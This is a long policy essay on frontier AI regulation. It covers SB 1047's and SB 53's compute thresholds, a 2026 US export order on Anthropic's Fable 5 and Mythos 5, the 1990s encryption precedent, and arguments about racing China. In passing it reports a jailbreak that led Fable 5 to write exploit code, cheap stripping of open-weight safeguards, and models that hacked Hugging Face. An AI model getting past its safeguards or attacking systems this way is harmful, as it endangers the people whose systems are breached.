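Waiting to act until harm occurs is risky because some harms are too large to deal with afterwards. A fraud law can punish the offender and compensate the victim, but neither remedy would help much after an attack with a biological weapon. Developers also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded its trained parameters, which is a good reason to test it before release. Similar rules already apply in other general-purpose fields. Drug companies have to test their products before selling them, and nobody describes that as a ban on chemistry. The important question is how much harmless work a particular rule would restrict, and the answer for SB 1047 is fairly clear from its text.

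### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 did not prohibit any technique or field of research. It imposed duties on developers of "covered models", which were those above the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds, and on anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning one (training it further for some purpose). A cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted as catastrophic only if it did more than $500 million in damage. Developers would have decided the details of their own safety protocols and published redacted versions. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), ordinary liability law already required AI developers to take "reasonable care", and the bill largely spelled out what that meant for frontier models.

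An early draft was closer to what Andreessen feared. Its summary on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, mentions a "limited duty exemption" that developers could claim before training, so the law would have applied before there was a model to test. The final bill was also weaker because, after an amendment that Anthropic requested, the attorney general could no longer sue over careless safety practices alone, but only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent.

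Brookings's analysis, published two days before the veto, identifies four public descriptions of the bill that were wrong or doubtful. Its author was clearly sympathetic to the bill, but most of the corrections rest on the wording of the drafts, which anyone can check.

Critics said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe. A group of researchers at Caltech called this "virtually impossible". They were right, but the bill did not require it. At the time it required "reasonable assurance", which under the bill's text "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Legislators later changed the standard to "reasonable care", which has centuries of case law behind it. Brookings thinks the change probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable.

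The claim about prison did the most to make the bill sound like an attack on research. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". One critic went further and imagined a state agency jailing people for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". The claim rested on the draft's perjury clause, but in California perjury means wilfully stating something you know to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. The claim was therefore misleading even before the legislature replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one. Brookings records a more reasonable worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might have abused the clause.

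The critics were mostly wrong about start-ups. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, said the bill would hurt "budding coders and entrepreneurs", and a16z claimed that it covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The bill covered small developers only if they spent sums that few of them have. The original version posed a greater risk to them because its threshold counted only computing power. As computing got cheaper, small companies would eventually have been able to afford enough of it to cross that threshold, so legislators added the $100 million condition.

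Li had a better case on the "kill switch", the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. She argued that this requirement would end open-weight releases, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. An amendment of 20 June limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but another clause still referred to "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings calls the text ambiguous on this point, and the final amendments clarified it.

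Even then, SB 1047 might have discouraged some open-weight releases. Brookings gives an estimate that people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and a jury might have decided that releasing a dangerous one showed a lack of reasonable care. This is the only way the bill could have stopped anyone from publishing something, and then only a finished model with dangerous abilities that had cost at least $100 million to train, not a paper explaining how to build one.

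### How much arithmetic is 10^26 operations?

A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a language model at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments the model learns from. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with one trillion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens:

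6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

A single AI chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 7,900 years, to do 10^26 operations. The table shows how long larger groups of the same chip would take if they never stopped.

| Number of chips | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 790 years | 7,900 years |
| 100 | 7.9 years | 79 years |
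| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 25,000 | 12 days | 116 days |

A university group running 100 chips for a year would reach barely one percent of the threshold. Students, mathematicians and nearly all start-ups were therefore far below it, whatever they were calculating.

Under SB 1047's two conditions, whether a model was covered depended on the price of computing as well as the amount used. By the same figures, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $140 million, and the model is covered. If the price falls to $1, the same training run costs $70 million and the model is exempt. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would have protected smaller companies but also exempted more and more equally capable models. To address this, *SB 1047* required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from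 2027.

SB 53, its successor, kept the 10^26 compute threshold but replaced the training-cost condition with a test of company size. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework, while those that meet only the compute threshold must publish a brief transparency report. Even *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, says the two thresholds give the law a "clear and narrow scope" for now, although it thinks the definition of a frontier model needs work.

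Legislators use computing power because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it against chips and electricity bills. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists similar qualities among the things the state must consider when it reviews SB 53's definitions: developers should know early whether the law covers them, and other parties should be able to verify it. Legislators want to regulate models with dangerous abilities, not the arithmetic itself. The number of operations is a proxy for those abilities, and it works only as long as they increase with the number of operations.

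### Capable models below the threshold

The link between training compute and capability has weakened faster than the drafters expected. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably less, wrote the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figures also include the training that follows a model's initial training on text. SB 53 counts operations in the same way, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a different counting method can't explain why these models fall below 10^26.

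"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26 operations. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26, and that methods developed since then cut the computation needed to a third. If he is right, Anthropic could now build an equally good model with 10^26 operations, and another threefold reduction would bring that down to about 3 × 10^25. Those are an outsider's estimates, but Kaplan expects the same trend. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single training run, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

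A serious incident may already have fallen outside the rules. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). McCandlish says the rules didn't cover the incident because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the technology site IT之家. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) interprets European law as having required developers to report it.

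The threshold misses leading products from one of the largest developers, and this is the strongest point critics of these laws can now make. In 2024 they objected that it would catch students and start-ups. In Hirschman's terms, their objection has moved from jeopardy to futility. The new objection does not support the claim that the laws ban mathematics, but it makes that claim more relevant to future rules, because some possible fixes would reach much further into research than SB 1047 did.

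### Lower thresholds and limits on research

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations for the models of large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said in October that a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress with that threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later put 10^25 at about a hundredth of what leading models use, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. Kaplan's disclosure undercuts that comparison, since most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, or ten times the proposed threshold. But Sacks is right that smaller companies could reach the lower threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25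 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Whether the rule would cover start-ups depends on how the law defines a large developer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested tying voluntary limits partly to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't capture anything the later training adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on a combined index of capabilities (137 against 149). A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

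Measuring the company instead of the model avoids some of these problems. Anthropic may need relatively little computing for each training run, but it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A threshold based on company spending could cover Anthropic without covering start-ups, but it would also miss a small firm with a very efficient method. California has yet to settle the matter. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies to cover among the open questions about SB 53, and the state's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due by 1 January 2027.

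Other proposals would limit research directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for federal law to include "speed limits" that would keep AI systems from taking over their own improvement entirely. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would have auditors check how companies divide their computing power, and models a 15% cap on the share used to make AI more capable. Somebody would then have to decide which experiments count towards the cap. Westover and Sheffield favour such limits but admit in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) that the boundary is fuzzy. They would rather restrict some harmless research than miss research that speeds AI up.

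The mathematics argument has force against rules like these because they would restrict research for what it might lead to, which is what Andreessen accused SB 1047 of doing. But the rules would apply to experiments on very large numbers of chips. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computing as negligible, so a researcher could still invent a better algorithm on paper and publish it.

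That freedom would be hard to preserve if efficiency kept improving. Some plans for international control assume that governments can let researchers publish new methods because inspectors will be watching every cluster of chips large enough to use them. The LessWrong thread raises the worry that Anthropic's figures undermine that assumption. If a few thousand unmonitored chips were enough to build a dangerous model, inspectors could no longer rely on finding the hardware, and officials would be tempted to keep the methods secret instead. This is the most plausible route to the classified mathematics that Andreessen warned about, but it is a remote prospect for now, since Kaplan still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

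## Does the encryption precedent apply to AI models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards. A small group of trusted organisations got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to use for defensive security work. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

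### The order and its reversal

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter from Commerce, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Officials can use such a letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) calls the instrument an executive order, but President Trump's executive order on AI that month was a separate document that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

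Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds that Commerce cited. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce used that rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world, which the law firm describes as "without precedent". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Two House members from each party wrote to Commerce to ask whether it had followed the statute's consultation process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

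The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

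David Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), presents both accounts. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, later told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported.

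On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The controls had lasted 18 days, too short to learn much about lost sales or whether the controls hindered any attacker.

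### What opponents took from the 1990s

Under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech", EFF recalled its own challenge to the encryption controls and argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. EFF also accepts that AI models raise new questions and that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation, but it wants the rules to treat companies evenly.

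Security experts relied on another 1990s argument, foreign availability. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, and that nearly 150 security leaders had signed the letter by 16 June. They said people could get the same results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Chinese models like Kimi 2.7, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They also feared that the order would weaken American cyber defences.

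The Chinese lab Z.ai launched a rival model, GLM-5.2, on 13 June, the day after the order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says this was no coincidence. It also says Z.ai released the model under an open licence that day, but only paying subscribers got it then. Z.ai released the open weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). On the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, Z.ai promises "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

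Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* also describes the unusual Saturday launch as marketing, but suggests that Z.ai was exploiting researchers' annoyance at hidden safeguards in Anthropic's models. Z.ai could not have trained a model of this size overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and advertising. The launch is still good evidence that foreign rivals will use an American control to win customers.

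### How a model differs from an encryption program

Bernstein's Snuffle was short enough for a person to read, and the source code for PGP fitted in a book. Printing GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters at 500 a page would take about 1.5 billion pages, and nobody could learn much by reading them. But the model file is only 1.51 terabytes, which a gigabit internet connection can carry in under three and a half hours. So once a company has published a model's weights, a government has no better chance of containing them than it had with PGP.

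A frontier AI model is much harder to reproduce than an encryption program. One good programmer with a textbook could write an encryption program, while a training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. A government can therefore keep a frontier model from almost everyone even after researchers have published the methods behind it. The encryption controls slowed the spread of products but not of knowledge, and controls on AI could delay products for much longer. The length of the delay depends partly on how fast better algorithms reduce the cost of training.

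The 1990s exporter also lost control of a program after selling a copy. Users of Fable 5 never receive its weights. They send requests over the internet to computers that run the model, and Anthropic can cut them off. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". A hosted model's servers are such a chokepoint, and Anthropic shut off access within hours. The cutoff was crude because the company could not distinguish foreign users from Americans at short notice. With more time it could probably check many business customers, although Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies also route requests through internal tools and automated agents.

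Access to a hosted model is easy to cut off, but it may not count as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

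Commerce would probably argue that a hosted model can leak through distillation, in which a rival sends it a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can also sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the compiled program, but the rules still don't count giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Under the existing rules, the essay's argument seems to me too strong to dismiss, but Congress could change the answer by passing the bill.

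Foreign availability was easier to test than it had been for Walker in the 1990s. Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the report and access to those models could repeat the test.

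The test covered what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, which is much less than the underlying model can do. Stamos himself told Axios that only Mythos 5 and an earlier version, Mythos Preview, could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. The foreign availability argument was therefore strong against the control on Fable 5 but weak against the one on Mythos 5.

The government's best argument is that only safeguards separate a Fable 5 user from the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak, which would get past those safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast suspension the conservative choice, because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later. This makes sense as a short emergency measure, but as a lasting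 standard it would keep every highly capable model off the market, since no developer can rule out a future jailbreak.

The two technologies also harm different people. Encryption hides data, so its spread mainly hurt the police and intelligence agencies that wanted to read that data, and the people they might have protected. Attackers can use a model like Mythos 5 to break into a hospital or a bank, which makes the case for control stronger than it ever was for encryption. But hospitals and banks can use the same model to find and repair flaws, so a control that cuts off everybody also leaves some of them exposed. Releasing the model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, avoids much of that exposure.

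A ban on access by foreign nationals also affects the people who build the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs were born abroad, and conclude that such a ban bars most engineers at American labs from accessing their own models. This overstates the effect, because the export rules do not count citizens or permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born. Rozenshtein makes the narrower point that a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

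### Are model weights speech?

Two years before the order, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argued that the encryption cases do not protect weights. The appeals court that sided with Bernstein stressed that people write source code for each other as well as for computers, and it declined to decide whether compiled programs were speech. Its opinion has no legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, which then ended in a settlement. Rozenshtein thinks weights are closer to compiled programs than to source code, because even a skilled engineer cannot read them and people use them mainly to make a computer do something.

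He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing somebody a padlock is the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, almost any object or act would count as speech, because each conveys information about itself.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If somebody published weights to protest regulation, the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win if its rule were important and narrow enough. Restricting weights might also violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate the rights of players.

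The best reply is that scientists who study models use published weights to communicate with one another. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned the government in 2024 that controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Researchers analyse weights with software to learn how a model works, and others need the same weights to check their findings. Scientists also need instruments to make sense of a DNA sequence, but few people would say that publishing one communicates nothing.

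Rozenshtein anticipates this comparison and answers that people mostly use weights to run models, not to describe anything. A court that looks at the main use of weights will probably agree with him. But by his reasoning, researchers have a good claim to an exemption, especially for small models, which are useful to study and pose little danger.

His argument is a weaker defense of the June order than it may appear. He thought users' rights would seldom depend on weights, because most people use models through the cloud, but Commerce cut off cloud access. Anthropic had not tried to publish Fable 5's weights, so the order raised the question of whether people have a right to use a model, which Rozenshtein left open. The slogan "code is speech" doesn't answer that question either, because Bernstein wanted to publish something he had written, while Anthropic's customers wanted to keep using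 a service.

### Export controls and domestic duties

An export control is meant to keep a technology from foreigners, so it largely fails if they can get an equivalent elsewhere. A duty to test models or publish safety information is meant to make the models people use safer. Like crash tests for cars, it can benefit a country even if other countries don't require the same. The table compares how far the main conclusions from the encryption dispute apply to each kind of rule.

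| Conclusion from the 1990s | Export controls on AI models | Domestic testing or disclosure duties |
|---|---|---|
| Controls can slow products but cannot contain knowledge | Applies to papers and published weights, but much less to hosted models | Mostly beside the point, because these duties do not depend on secrecy |
| Foreign equivalents undermine a control | Applies if the foreign model has the same dangerous ability | Applies in part, since untested foreign models can still cause harm |
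| Exporters lose some sales, but the total is hard to estimate | Applies, and customers may also stop trusting American access | Applies less if foreign companies selling in the country have the same duties |
| Source code can be speech | Unsettled for weights and for access to a model | Matters if officials can block publication; forced disclosure raises a separate speech question |
| Controls can make law-abiding people less secure | Applies when defenders lose a useful model | Applies if testing delays a useful model, but testing can also find flaws |

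Opposing the June order is therefore consistent with supporting mandatory testing, and Anthropic did both. It said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Still, a testing law that lets officials block a release is close to a licence, much closer than SB 53's disclosure and reporting duties are.

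Governments can also use export controls to influence products at home. The Clinton administration did so when it tied exports of 56-bit encryption to key recovery. In June 2026 Anthropic added the new filter before Commerce lifted the controls, and promised officials expanded early access to future models. Anthropic describes its promises as building on nearly two years of joint testing, but it was in a weak position to refuse while its newest models were offline at the government's insistence. DW reported that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after a government request. This use of export power is one of the closest parallels between the two disputes, and it can affect American users even when the rule concerns foreigners.

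### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of access the US Commerce Department treated as an export in June.

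The draft also exempts technology that companies or researchers have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. American rules have a similar exception for published software. China's commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. A smaller group of technologies could not be exported at all. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, lists the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, as part of this group. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, and exporters had to register certain transfers in the meantime.

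Under the draft, Chinese officials would keep some power over future models, so a new one from Z.ai might need a licence. They would not try to recover models whose weights are already public, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In July Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

Such limits would weaken the foreign availability argument against American controls. Encryption products came from dozens of countries, so no single government could have cut off the supply. Today the strongest open-weight models come mainly from China, and whether they remain available depends heavily on the Chinese government.

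## Would regulation let China win?

American worries about losing to China in AI date mostly from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to become a world leader in the technology by 2030. The Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in the same year Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that Altman's story was a sales pitch.

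While Altman was asking for money, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used China to argue about regulation. He did so in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked what kind of regulation would not help. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg answered that companies should get special consent for features like face recognition, but that American firms had to be able to innovate in these areas "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He accepted a rule and argued about how strict it should be, a more modest position than many later speakers took.

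In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, concluded that the government should do more because of the same competition with China. It recommended more public money for research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

Marc Andreessen turned the argument back against regulation in June 2023, when he wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". His firm then paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, to tell Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements about a race with China. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

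We can trace this argument's spread directly, rather than infer it from similar wording. Andreessen's firm applied the argument from a general essay to a particular California bill, and Meta, formerly Facebook, was still paying to spread it seven years after Zuckerberg's testimony.

### The same premise on both sides of the chip dispute

The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for tighter controls, warning that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks took a similar view while he was Trump's AI adviser. He thought it better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a strong reason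 to build its own chips.

Amodei and Sacks both want to beat China, but they mean different things by it. Amodei is worried about who first builds AI powerful enough to give a country a lasting military advantage, so he wants to deny China what it needs to build such AI. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which a country cannot achieve by refusing to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours the export controls, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Sacks could accept that estimate and still think the sales worthwhile if they kept Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

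People have also cited China to justify policies that have little to do with chips or safety. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal it made, including looser copyright limits on training data. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer.

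Because the argument is this flexible, wanting to stay ahead of China isn't enough to determine which policy to adopt, though the argument could still be right. Transformer emphasises the money that investors and defence companies stand to make from a race, though it discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, also backed two research groups that appear to have shaped Biden's China policy.

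### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

The argument had an unusually direct effect in May 2026. A month earlier Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. The White House drafted an executive order in response and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign it on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

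Sacks, who had by then left the White House, had telephoned Trump that morning. He reportedly told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead.

The draft was mild. The National Security Agency would have run secret tests to decide which models were advanced enough to be covered. The developer of such a model could then have given the government and chosen "trusted partners" access for up to 90 days before release, so they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had the model. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. Sacks therefore objected mainly to what the programme might become.

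Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by crediting American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order remained voluntary and still ruled out licensing, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The main change was to shorten the review period from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

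Accounts differ on when the 30 days end. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) describes them as a review before public release. BGR describes them as a period before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. If BGR is right, the public might wait longer than 30 days.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction but worried that the head of the National Security Agency had too much discretion, which the government could use against companies it was in a dispute with. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for much more in May, urging Trump to make testing mandatory.

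Trump gave concern about China as his reason, though it may not have been the whole reason. One source told reporters that he "just hates regulation". The argument delayed the order by twelve days, and the longest possible review then became 60 days shorter, but the government still set up a review. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that a White House without a settled process would improvise under pressure, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department abruptly imposed its export controls on Anthropic's newest models.

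### How long is the American lead?

Trump's concern makes most sense if the lead is short. Federal and California laws don't bind a laboratory in Beijing. If American developers are only a few months ahead, a rule that delays them by a few months could leave the most capable models with companies that American officials can't inspect. People who worry about safety have reason to share this concern, because foreign models can do harm across borders. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on six versions of the Firefox web browser. The model used repairs that had not yet reached users to build a working attack on each for about $1,000, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. An American testing law for American developers would not have covered that model.

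The lead is hard to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. For each major open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored as well on a common index of capability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the top score to 368.

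The same gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi's weights. It then grew without any setback at Moonshot, because this method adds a day to the gap every day until a better open-weight model comes out. A speaker can therefore make the lead look longer or shorter by choosing the date.

Raschka compared open-weight models with proprietary ones, not China with the United States. For now the two comparisons are nearly the same, because the leading proprietary models are American and the leading open-weight ones are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. But companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased models, which his figures don't include.

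Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best proprietary models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between two OpenAI models from the spring, GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), while the best proprietary models had reached 171. Some of those scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison predates Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, put the overall American lead at six to nine months.

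Three months is therefore near the bottom of the range, which makes it the fairest figure to use in testing whether delay matters.

### What would a 30-day wait cost?

Suppose an American developer finishes a model today, and a Chinese developer will finish an equally good one in 90 days. With no rule, the American model goes on sale 90 days before its rival. If it first spends 30 days in government testing, it goes on sale 60 days before:

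90 − 30 = 60 days

The American developer loses a third of its commercial lead, which matters, but it has the model the whole time. Its engineers can use it to write code and run experiments, and they can start training the next model on schedule. That model and the one after it will also come out 60 days ahead of their rivals.

Now suppose the rule made developers wait 30 days before training each model. Each wait would also delay every later model. The table shows how the lead would change if each model had to be finished before work on the next began and Chinese developers kept to the same schedule throughout.

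| Model | Lead with no rule | Lead with a 30-day wait before each release | Lead with a 30-day wait before each training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Second | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Third | 90 days | 60 days | None |
| Fourth | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days behind |

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, acknowledged that someone could sincerely object to the "compounding cost" of slowing AI development. A delay in releasing a model compounds only if it also slows research, for example by postponing the sales that pay for more computers. A delay before training compounds because it slows research directly. So an argument about China that is weak against the June order could be strong against some proposals to limit AI research itself.

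The length of the wait matters too. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September by Raschka's count, 64 days before the release of the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an equally good Chinese model that anybody could download. A full 30-day review would have cut that lead to 34 days. Under the 90-day maximum in the May draft, Fable 5.1 could have reached the public on 30 November, 26 days after Kimi. Critics of the draft therefore had a much better case than critics of the order Trump signed.

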